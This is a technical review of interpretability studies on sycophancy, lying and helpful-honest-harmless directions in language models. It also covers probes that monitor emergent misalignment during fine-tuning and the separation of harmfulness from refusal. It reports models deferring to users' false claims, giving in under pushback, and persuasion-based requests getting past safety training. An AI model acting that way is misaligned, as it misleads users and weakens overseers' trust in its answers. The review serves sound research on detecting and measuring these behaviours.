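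The procedure for "factual lying" was the same, except that the prompts asked whether a statement was true or false and used different trivia. Pandey then compared about the top √*N* heads on each list, where *N* is the number of heads in the model. Chance would produce an overlap of about one head. In Gemma 2 2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same. Across twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

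These rankings measure how much a head's output changes, which may or may not affect the answer. Pandey tested for an effect with patching, which means running the model on two prompts, copying part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measuring how far the answer shifts. Path patching does this for a single connection, such as one from a head to a later head. The effects of 275 connections in Gemma 2 2B correlated at 0.993 between sycophancy and factual lying. In Microsoft's Phi-4, where the comparison also included instructed lying, the correlations were 0.988 or higher. Patching whole heads gave weaker agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where only 3 of the top 15 heads matched and the effects correlated at 0.49.

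Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B by setting their outputs to zero raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But if the model relied on these heads to recognize false statements, silencing them should have hurt its true-or-false judgments. The effect on sycophancy also varies between models. In Qwen3 8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. In two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads can do the same job.

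### What the shared heads detect

Pandey's labels help explain the overlap.

| Name of the task | What differs within a pair of prompts |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's answer is right |
| Factual lying | Whether the statement is true |
| Instructed lying | Whether the prompt tells the model to lie |
| Opinion agreement | Agreement or disagreement with a claim such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza" |

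The first two rows both compare false content with true content. Neither label depends on what the model does, and the factual-lying prompts contain no lies by the model. Pandey explicitly uses "lying" to mean a signal that separates true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent. So the result shows that the same heads respond to falsehood whether it comes from a user or appears in an isolated statement. This is good convergent evidence for a falsehood signal, but weaker evidence about sycophancy.

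The direction that Pandey calls "sycophancy" also doesn't behave as its name suggests, and "the user is wrong" would be a better name for it. Removing it made models more sycophantic instead of less. Agreement with mistaken users rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma 2 27B, and by 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma, the direction promotes words such as "none" and "nothing", while its opposite promotes "yep" and "agreed".

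The overlap is smaller when the labels have less in common. Across seven models, instructed lying shares a median of 36% of its top heads with sycophancy. In Gemma 2 2B, it shares 6 of 15, while a control task that involves no judgment of correctness shares 5 of 15. Most of the overlap between instructed lying and sycophancy may therefore come from heads that many tasks use.

### The same heads, writing different things

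The shared heads write related but distinct vectors for sycophancy and factual lying. Pandey computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each of the top 20 heads in six models. The model averages ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3 8B to 0.81 in Gemma 2 2B, and only Gemma's was above 0.56. Values for individual heads ranged from −0.27 to 0.91, so a few heads wrote in partly opposite directions for the two tasks.

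Directions in the whole residual stream had cosines of 0.44 to 0.73, but scrambled labels can also give high values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was 0.44, and 5% of scrambled comparisons exceeded 0.38.

A researcher can't infer a shared construct from shared heads alone. In five models, many of the same heads rank near the top for sycophancy, factual lying and opinion agreement. Yet the opinion direction is nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. Pandey takes this as evidence that the heads don't simply carry one truth direction under several names. Gemma 3 27B, which Pandey left out of the per-head analysis, has a similar mismatch within the factual tasks. Sycophancy and factual lying share 8 of its 15 top heads, but the average cosine is only 0.06. Pandey attributes this mismatch to unusually large outputs in the model's first layer.

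In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the heads resemble a shared method. Different tasks can use the same heads because they all require the model to evaluate a claim. A shared construct would also require similar directions, and similar effects on behavior when a researcher changes those directions.

### Why earlier probes disagreed

In an appendix, Pandey tries to reconcile the shared heads with the earlier failures by arguing that trained probes pick up features specific to each task, so their weights are nearly perpendicular, whereas a difference of means captures only what the tasks share. Pandey uses this to explain why transfer in Gemma still reaches the AUROC of 0.83 mentioned earlier.

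This explanation has problems. Another appendix describes the probe that produced the 0.83 as ordinary logistic regression on the full residual stream, so its success didn't depend on finding a special subspace. A difference of means also includes task-specific differences. And a low cosine doesn't rule out good transfer.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different things. Ying and colleagues used only cases in which the model had given in, and read the activations over its answer. Pandey read them before the reply and included every prompt with a wrong opinion, even those where the model then corrected the user. In Pandey's tests, the user's mistake swayed Llama 3.3 70B, which both studies used, only 3.5% of the time. The head rankings for that model therefore come almost entirely from cases in which it resisted. A user's mistake could leave a much weaker trace in the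 activations when a model gives in than when it resists.

Qwen3 8B provides better evidence that a model can register a mistake internally and still agree with it. It agreed with mistaken users in 100% of Pandey's held-out tests, yet a probe trained to separate wrong from right opinions in this model also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC was similar in Mistral 7B (0.84) but much lower in Qwen2.5 1.5B (0.61).

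Training against sycophancy supports the same conclusion. Pandey fine-tuned Mistral 7B to correct mistaken users, which cut its sycophancy from 28% to 2%, but the transfer AUROC barely changed (0.844 before and 0.836 after). We would expect this if the probe detects whether the user is wrong, because the training doesn't change that.

### How the user's opinion gets in

Detecting a mistake can't explain why a model agrees with it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. They used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user says, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)." They patched activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one and measured how far this restored the original answer.

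A head that restores the answer might carry the opinion, or it might only help to produce the final letter. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues added a control with no opinion, in which they swapped the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. This also changes the model's letter, but only because the correct answer has moved. Patching affected the control only from layer 17 onward, where the model selects an answer. When the prompt contained an opinion, patching had an effect from around layer 12. The user's opinion therefore enters several layers before the answer is selected, and biases the selection.

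Probes on the early heads could detect the answer the user had suggested but were poor at detecting the correct one. Silencing a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and left accuracy nearly intact. In Gemma 2 2B, silencing Pandey's heads had the opposite effect, and Chen and colleagues think those heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion. The two results are compatible because sycophantic agreement on facts seems to involve both a signal that the claim is false and a separate tendency to give the user's answer. Only the first has an obvious counterpart in other kinds of lying.

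Which heads are involved also depends on the form of the pressure. When the user named an answer, 8 of the top 10 early heads stayed the same whether the question was multiple-choice or open-ended, whether the user spoke before or after the model's first answer, and whether the user gave the answer's letter or described it in other words. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10. Several of the new heads carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. The two forms of pressure produce what researchers call sycophantic agreement in different ways.

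### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy also includes flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. It used only questions, such as 18 − 12, that the model reliably answered correctly when no user had offered an opinion.

| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
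| Model disagrees | Incorrect disagreement | Correct disagreement |

Vennemeyer and colleagues added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, regardless of whether the claim was true. A good test of distinctness requires varying the traits independently like this. In Qwen3 30B, the praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine 0.99), but had separated by layer 25 (cosine 0.07) and moved moderately closer again after layer 30. The overall pattern was the same in four other models.

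The evidence that praise differs from agreement is convincing. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret, because they differ only in whether the user's claim is true. A model that represented agreement and truth, with nothing specific to sycophancy, could produce the same cosines. Suppose each activation contains +*a* if the model agrees and −*a* if it disagrees, and +*t* if the claim is true and −*t* if it is false. If all four boxes in the table are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with the other three boxes gives:

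- Sycophantic agreement: *w* = (4/3)(*a* − *t*)
- Genuine agreement: *w* = (4/3)(*a* + *t*)

If *a* and *t* are perpendicular, the cosine between these directions is (|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²). A cosine of 0.99 means *t* is about 7% as long as *a*, and a cosine of 0.07 means it is about 93% as long. The split could therefore mean only that information about truth appears later in the model than information about agreement.

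Steering could show whether the model uses the directions separately. In the same Qwen model, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behavior by an average of 16.6 points across layers, while the largest effect on either of the other behaviors averaged 1.0 point. The starting rates made it easy for the vector to look this selective. Before steering, the model agreed with virtually all true claims and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A vector that made the model agree more with everything would also have raised agreement with false claims without changing agreement with true ones, which was already near 100%. A vector for general disagreement would have lowered genuine agreement and left sycophantic agreement near zero.

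Their test on questions about common misconceptions avoids this problem, because the model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement vector raised this to 52.7% in one direction and lowered it to 45.3% in the other. Genuine agreement stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its original 6.2%, although a different vector could raise it to 9.1%. This is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement can change separately, but the effects are small.

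Prompts also confound attempts to divide sycophancy into finer types. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, used system prompts to make a Gemma 2 model agree out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. Probes separated the three modes perfectly, while a classifier given only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. But each mode had its own system prompt, which a probe could detect. Without those prompts, when only the situation put pressure on the model, the modes were still 96.7% separable, but the situations also differed between modes. Jain and colleagues also found that the modes largely share attention heads, and that removing the directions for a mode barely changed the output. So we don't know whether the model has three kinds of sycophancy or just represents three kinds of prompt.

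### Facts, opinions and double dissociation

A model can also defer to a user on matters of opinion, where there may be no truth to conceal. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compare this with deferring on facts, using a standard from research on brain injury. Suppose one patient can read but can't recognize faces. The two abilities may be separate, or recognizing faces may be harder and suffer first from any damage. If a second patient can recognize faces but can't read, difficulty becomes a much less plausible explanation. Researchers call this pair of cases a double dissociation. The equivalent in a language model would be one intervention that changes factual sycophancy but not opinion sycophancy, and another that does the reverse.

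Baez and colleagues built conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant pushes back, and the user insists with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." They compared replies that gave in with replies that didn't. The table shows how well probes and steering vectors from each kind of sycophancy worked on both kinds. The steering columns give the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

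| Built from | Tested on | AUROC, Gemma 3 12B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | Steering, Gemma | Steering, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 68 | 22 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 | 82 | 19 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 | 80 | 59 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 | 64 | 11 |

The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a largely unified representation and Llama has more distinct ones. If so, "sycophancy" could name one construct in one model and two in another, and a developer would need to repeat the validation for each model.

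The steering results in Llama show a dissociation in only one direction, though. The opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy far more than factual sycophancy (59 points against 11), but the factual vector changed both by about the same amount (22 and 19). This could be because opinions in Llama are easier to shift, or because the factual vector is weak.

In Gemma, sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions may also look alike partly because the replies use similar wording. A classifier that saw only the text of Gemma's replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, close to the probes' scores. It may have relied on stock phrases. Gemma opens one sample reply with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and another with "You're right to push back." A probe that detected such phrases would transfer well between facts and opinions. In Llama, the text classifier's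 AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.84, so wording could account for a little less of what the probes detect in the activations.

These replies are also doubtful examples of lying. Another model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the assistant's original correction or disagreement, so a reply that drops it doesn't show that Gemma or Llama abandoned a position of its own.

### Does a sycophancy vector just make a model disagree?

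Researchers usually count a sycophancy vector as successful if it makes the model agree less with users' opinions, but a vector that made the model disagree with everything would also pass this test. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, proposes testing the model on both sides of every topic. For example, a user tells the model that the Earth is flat and, in a separate conversation, that it is round. A vector specific to sycophancy should not reduce the model's agreement that the Earth is round.

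The test also helps identify sycophancy before any steering. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to movies, but usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so it seems to have a stable preference rather than to be flattering the user. On cats versus dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took.

Buchan steered the model with a difference-of-means vector for disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where the model sided with everyone. Agreement with correct facts started at a similarly high level but fell by only 14% or 20%, depending on the calculation. The vector therefore wasn't specific to sycophancy, but it reduced sycophantic agreement more than agreement with facts. A random vector produced only a small difference between the two kinds of topic.

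One interpretation is that stored knowledge supports agreement about the Earth, while agreement about cats depends on little besides the prompt. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Replacing it with a neutral prompt lowered agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5% without any steering. Under the neutral prompt, the same vector at half the strength lowered agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3 points under the friendly prompt.

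Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy different regions of activation space, and that the steering vector overlaps equally with both. The difference between the regions could come from subject matter, because most sycophantic topics were matters of taste and the factual ones were not. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a related control for multiple-choice tests, which reverses the order of the options to separate a change in sycophancy from a change in the tendency to answer "Agree".

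### Can a probe tell when a model will give in?

Few of these contrasts isolate the decision to give in. That requires holding the question fixed and comparing the times the model caves with the times it doesn't. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. After a model correctly answered a trivia question, a user pushed back in one of four ways, and the models switched to a wrong answer 42% and 43% of the time, respectively. The researchers read the activations just before the second reply, so the probe couldn't rely on an apology in that reply.

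Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for giving in to pushback in Qwen or Llama. In the full study, the best AUROC on questions left out of the training data was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. Both were far below the minimum of 0.70 they had set in advance, and Llama's was no better than the result with scrambled labels. The same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all with an AUROC of 1.000, so it can find a direction when a strong one exists. An earlier pilot with 52 conversations had seemed to find a direction for giving in, using a difference-of-means probe with an AUROC of 0.81. But that probe was tested on the examples used to build it, and with about 30 times as many dimensions as examples, a difference of means can separate almost any labels.

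The models' behavior doesn't suggest a single tendency to give in, either. "Are you sure?" changed Qwen's answer more often than an emotional appeal did (50% against 38%), while the emotional appeal changed Llama's answer more often (52% against 38%). Ranking the two models by sycophancy would therefore give opposite orders for the two kinds of pressure.

Larger models may have a clearer signal, and the residual stream may be the wrong place to look for it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied similar reversals in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. A residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy in Gemma, but its examples included the model's second reply, whose wording may reveal the label. Steering is more informative. In Llama, steering selected attention heads raised accuracy after a challenge from 37.2% to 49.3%, compared with only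 39.0% for steering the residual stream. A system prompt asking the model to stay truthful did almost as well as steering the heads, at 48.2%.

Genadi and colleagues also report limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and earlier truth directions. Pandey attributes this to differences in prompt format, which may well contribute, but the labels also differ. Genadi and colleagues label whether the model abandons a correct answer, while Pandey labels whether the user is wrong. A direct test would use only prompts in which the user is wrong and check whether the falsehood signal is as strong when the model agrees as when it objects. If it is, factual sycophancy meets at least one condition for lying. If the signal is weaker when the model agrees, the model may have been persuaded.

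## Are honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness separate directions?

Developers often describe the assistant they want as helpful, honest and harmless. These qualities can conflict, as when the answer "I don't know" is honest and harmless but unhelpful. In 2026 two groups compared directions for all three in small open models. One found that the directions overlap, and the other found that the honesty and harmlessness directions are almost perpendicular.

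### Directions from system prompts

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They built directions for seven traits in four models. They counted honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and corrigibility (accepting human correction) as desirable, and sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence as undesirable.

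For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues used five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activation just before the model's reply. The trait's direction is the difference between the mean activations for the encouraging and discouraging prompts. The table gives the average cosine similarities between the directions for different traits.

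| Model | Among desirable traits | Among undesirable traits | Between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 |

The traits form two opposing blocks, although the undesirable block barely appears in Qwen. No two traits share a direction. The largest absolute cosine between any two traits in any model is 0.66, far below the 0.9 or more that a shared comply-or-violate contrast produced for organizational values.

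Some of the overlap comes from the prompts. One prompt meant to discourage power-seeking describes the model as "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight", so the power-seeking direction is partly the corrigibility direction reversed.

To check the effect of wording, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts. The directions from the paraphrased prompts had an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals, so each trait's direction is much more similar to its paraphrased version than to the other traits' directions. Campbell and Fiske's third criterion requires this pattern, but the paraphrases keep the same behavior, intensity and questions, so they are hardly a different method, and the 0.88 is closer to a measure of reliability.

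We can apply the same rough arithmetic to these figures as to the invented matrix. Reversing the undesirable directions, so that all seven point toward good behavior, gives an average cosine of about 0.33 across the four models. If each direction is a sum of independent parts, about 33% of its squared length is common to all the traits, 55% is specific to the trait (0.88 − 0.33), and 12% depends on the wording. The trait-specific part includes anything the paraphrases preserved, such as the particular behaviors the prompts describe.

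### Directions from answers

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate dataset for each value. Its honesty examples are correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA. Its harmlessness examples are pairs of replies to the same person, where the reply that human annotators preferred is labelled harmless and the other harmful. For helpfulness, it compares replies with high and low ratings.

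They ran each question and answer through a model and trained a probe on every attention head at the last token. For each value, they kept the 15% of heads whose probes were most accurate. They then measured the angle between two values' difference-of-means directions in each head the values shared. The table shows the average angles.

| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Helpfulness and honesty | Harmlessness and honesty |
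|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64° | 84° | 94° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66° | 83° | 94° |
| Qwen3 8B | 72° | 80° | 87° |
| Qwen3 4B | 69° | 79° | 89° |

The directions for harmlessness and honesty are the closest to perpendicular in all four models. One sentence in the paper incorrectly lists helpfulness and honesty as the closest, contradicting the paper's table. Each head's output has 128 numbers, and random directions in 128 dimensions are usually within about 5 degrees of perpendicular, so the similarity between harmlessness and helpfulness is well beyond chance.

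In every model, harmlessness shares more heads with honesty than with helpfulness, but its direction is more similar to helpfulness's. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness shares 95 of its top 15% of heads (about 154) with honesty and 86 with helpfulness, compared with about 23 expected by chance. As with sycophancy and opinion agreement, using the same heads is weak evidence of a shared construct.

### Why the answers differ

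The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. The average cosine among desirable traits in Llama 3.1 8B is 0.37, or an angle of 68 degrees, which is close to the 64 degrees Ma and colleagues found between harmlessness and helpfulness in the same model. The results differ mainly on honesty, and that difference can't be due only to the choice of models, because both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B.

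| | Nghiem and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between positive and negative examples | The system prompt | The answer |
| Questions | The same 30 for every trait | A different dataset for each value |
| When the activation is recorded | Before the model replies | After an answer from the dataset |
| Where | Residual stream, one layer | Individual attention heads |
| What "honesty" means | An instruction to be honest | A correct answer |

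The last row may matter most. Ma and colleagues' honesty direction is a truth direction. There is little reason for correct answers to common misconceptions to resemble harmless replies, so we would expect an angle near 90 degrees. Instructions to be honest and instructions to be harmless, however, both describe a kind of character. The two studies may have measured different constructs that share the name "honesty" (a jingle).

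The system prompts could also inflate the overlap. Each trait's prompts contrast a well-behaved assistant with a badly behaved one, so every direction can reflect that general difference. Using the same questions for every trait also gives the directions something in common.

Ma and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness directions are the most similar pair, which could be method variance. They are the only pair whose labels both come from people judging the quality of replies, since the honesty labels come from the facts. If annotators favor clear, polite writing in both datasets, the two directions will partly measure those qualities.

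To settle the question, researchers would need to build all three directions in both ways, at the same place in the same model. They would also need examples that show one value without another, such as accurate but dangerous answers and kind but untrue replies.

### A general "good assistant" factor

Psychologists call something that raises or lowers many scores together a general factor. The halo effect can produce one. Thorndike blamed it for the high correlation between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. In that case the factor lies in the rater, and the teachers' real qualities may be unrelated to each other.

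Directions for desirable traits could overlap for a similar reason, if the people who label the examples let one good quality influence their judgment of another. The overlap could also come from prompts that contrast good characters with bad ones. Or the model may represent good qualities as related, because they occur together in its training text or because developers reward them together. The general factor would be a property of the model only in this third case.

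Some evidence from outside the assistant setting suggests that moral qualities overlap. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports earlier work on directions for moral foundations, which are basic moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The average cosine between these directions was 0.23 to 0.27, and their largest shared component accounted for 38% of the variance, compared with 18% for random directions. Moral foundations theory groups the foundations into two clusters, one about individuals and one about groups, but the directions showed no sign of that division.

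#### One main direction of change

Nghiem and colleagues' main experiment seems to support a general factor more strongly. They fine-tuned each of their four models three times on each of four datasets, for 48 runs in total. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some harmful requests with compliant replies, and mathematics problems as a harmless control. They measured how far each run moved the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts along each of the seven trait directions.

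A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation among the runs. All the desirable traits have positive weights on it, the largest being harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52), with honesty at 0.30 and corrigibility at 0.21. All the undesirable traits have negative weights. When training lowers the score for one desirable trait, it tends to lower the others too.

Overlapping directions would produce such an axis even if training shifted activations at random. If a training run shifts the activation by a vector δ, the score for trait *i* changes by *d*ᵢ · δ, where *d*ᵢ is that trait's direction. If δ is equally likely to point anywhere, the covariance between the changes in two traits is proportional to the cosine between their directions. With seven directions whose cosines are all 0.33, the main axis would account for (1 + 6 × 0.33)/7, or 43%, of the variance in a very large sample.

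Nghiem and colleagues made three checks for this problem:

- They replaced the movement in each run with a random movement of the same length. The main axis then explained no more than 54.5% of the variance in 95% of simulations.
- They transformed the scores to remove the overlap between the directions. The main axis's share fell from 78.6% to 56.9% for the four models together, although it stayed between 67% and 98% within each model.
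- They analyzed the raw changes in activation without using trait directions at all. One axis still explained 37% to 78% of the variance, depending on the model.

So overlap accounts for a good part of the 78.6%, but fine-tuning really does move these models mostly in one direction.

It's less clear that this direction represents goodness. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far (both shifts had a cosine of about 0.98 with the main axis). Mathematics practice is unlikely to make a model less moral, so the axis may instead measure how far training has moved the model from its starting point.

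*The Assistant Axis* gives a reason to expect this. In three larger models, the main component among directions for 240 traits runs from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. The same analysis of 275 roles puts consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, ghosts and hermits at the other. The model's default assistant persona is near the consultant end. Since a bard is unlike an assistant but not wicked, the general factor may be resemblance to the default assistant, which developers have trained to be helpful, honest and harmless at once.

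This factor explains only part of the variance among the roles, since explaining 70% of it took 4 to 19 components, depending on the model. The main components were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma, so chat training did not create the factor from scratch.

Nghiem and colleagues' results also come from comparing training runs rather than answers within one model. Two traits can fall together whenever someone fine-tunes a model, even if that model distinguishes them in each answer. Similarly, flu lowers both a person's running speed and their chess rating, though running and chess are different skills.

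#### What the main axis misses

The full set of seven trait scores contains useful information that the main axis lacks. Two Llama runs moved equally far along that axis, but their seven trait scores differed. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of test questions, while the one trained on subtle misinformation gave them to 29.2%.

The difference is large overall. Nghiem and colleagues trained detectors to flag dangerous models, then tested them on 468 snapshots from training runs on new datasets. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 met that threshold.

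| Input to the detector | Dangerous snapshots missed | Safe snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| One "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The "evil" direction follows the persona-vectors method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous snapshots, so the choice of traits matters.

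The success of seven traits together isn't evidence for seven constructs. A detector that used only the honesty direction missed just 2.8% of the dangerous snapshots. If honesty alone does nearly as well as all seven, the main axis probably failed because it discarded the relevant part of the change, which the honesty direction happened to keep. There was also almost no agreement between models on which traits were most useful. Nghiem and colleagues describe the seven traits as a joint coordinate system and warn against treating them as separate probes of behavior.

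### "Good" and "true" on one axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, make the broader claim that a model's different judgments share one representation. They asked Qwen2.5 14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then took its activations from just before it answered and found the direction along which these varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and positions along it correlated with the model's decisions at 0.89.

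The researchers call it the valence-assent axis because they think it carries both valence (whether something is good) and assent (whether the model accepts a claim). To test this, they found the main direction of variation in two other tasks. In one, the model classified words as positive or negative. In the other, it judged statements about the alphabet, such as "a comes before b".

Scores on the original axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word direction and at 0.995 with scores on the alphabet direction. The directions themselves were much less alike, with similarities of 0.56 and 0.64.

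The gap between these two sets of numbers follows from the covariance formula for score correlations. Let *c* be the cosine between the original axis and a task's main direction. Suppose the activations vary *k* times as much along that main direction as along the rest of the original axis. The scores then have a correlation of:

*r* = *c* / √(*c*² + (1 − *c*²)/*k*)

For the alphabet task, *c* = 0.64 and *r* = 0.995 imply that *k* is about 140. When one direction dominates a task this much, almost any direction that overlaps with it will produce similar scores. Even a cosine of 0.3 would give a correlation of 0.97. The correlation of 0.995 shows that the original axis ranks alphabet statements much as the alphabet direction does, but not that the model uses one direction for both kinds of judgment.

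All these tasks end in a forced choice, and Lu and colleagues recorded the activations just before it, so the answer the model is about to give may dominate them. In several models, the axis predicted the model's own answer much better than the correct one. For Gemma 2 9B, it predicted the model's alphabet answers with an AUROC of 1.00 and the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.71. "Truth" would be the wrong name for such an axis, and "assent" fits better. The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.94 for its own answers and 1.00 for the correct ones.

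The steering tests are more persuasive. Moving activations along the axis changed how models classified the mood of news headlines, even though the headline task used different answer letters. Steering also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no reliable effect on "apple" and "banana". In a task that asked for written reasoning, steering against the right answer made the model argue that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". Steering had significant effects on value judgments and headline classifications in all eight models tested.

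These results support a shared influence on agreeing and approving. They don't show that honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness are a single construct, because Lu and colleagues did not build directions for those values. Valence also doesn't depend on a forced choice. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted a valence direction from nine short emotional stories, with no question to answer. That direction separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of 0.83. Nobody has tested whether assent also lies along it.

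An assent axis would be a particular problem for probes built from yes-or-no answers. Two of the lie detectors that von Klinski and colleagues compared are built from "yes" and "no" answers, one to "Are you a helpful AI?" and the other to "Are you being deceptive?" In Llama, their AUROCs were almost mirror images on three of the five tests. We would expect this if both probes mostly detected "yes" versus "no", since "yes" is the good answer to one question and the bad answer to the other. The other two tests don't show the pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation.

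### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

"Harmlessness" may itself cover at least two things, recognizing that a request is harmful and refusing it, because a model can do the first without the second. Researchers often treat the two as the same. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes a "refusal direction" built from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, so the labels show whether a request was harmful, not whether the model refused it. The defense against attacks on safety training proposed in *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) uses a refusal direction to score how harmful a prompt is.

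Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying cases where a model mistakenly accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. They compared the activations for these mistakes with those for correct behavior, both at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the formatting that tells the model to begin its reply.

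At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept resembled other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, and the same request resembled harmless ones that the model accepted.

Zhao and colleagues built a direction at each of these points. Steering with either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions differ. They therefore added a question to each request, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction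 produces refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm.

This test is flawed because the refusal direction may promote words such as "No" regardless of the question, which would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgment had changed. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' post about the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words associated with refusal. A fairer test would also ask whether the prompt is safe, so that "No" means harmful. If the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment, the model should still answer "Certainly" to this second question, but if the direction just promotes "No", the model should answer "No" to both.

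The evidence from the model's mistakes doesn't have this problem. The model's internal harmfulness signal can also be used to detect harmful requests. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, a classifier based on this signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens for unsafe content.

#### More than one kind of refusal

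Refusal may not be a single thing either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions built from harmful and benign requests, each split by whether the model refused or answered. The usual refusal direction contrasts refused harmful requests with answered benign ones, so both the request and the response differ. In one comparison, its cosine with a direction built only from refused and answered benign requests was about 0.10. Repeated versions of the usual direction had a cosine of 0.96 with their reference, so noise can't explain the difference.

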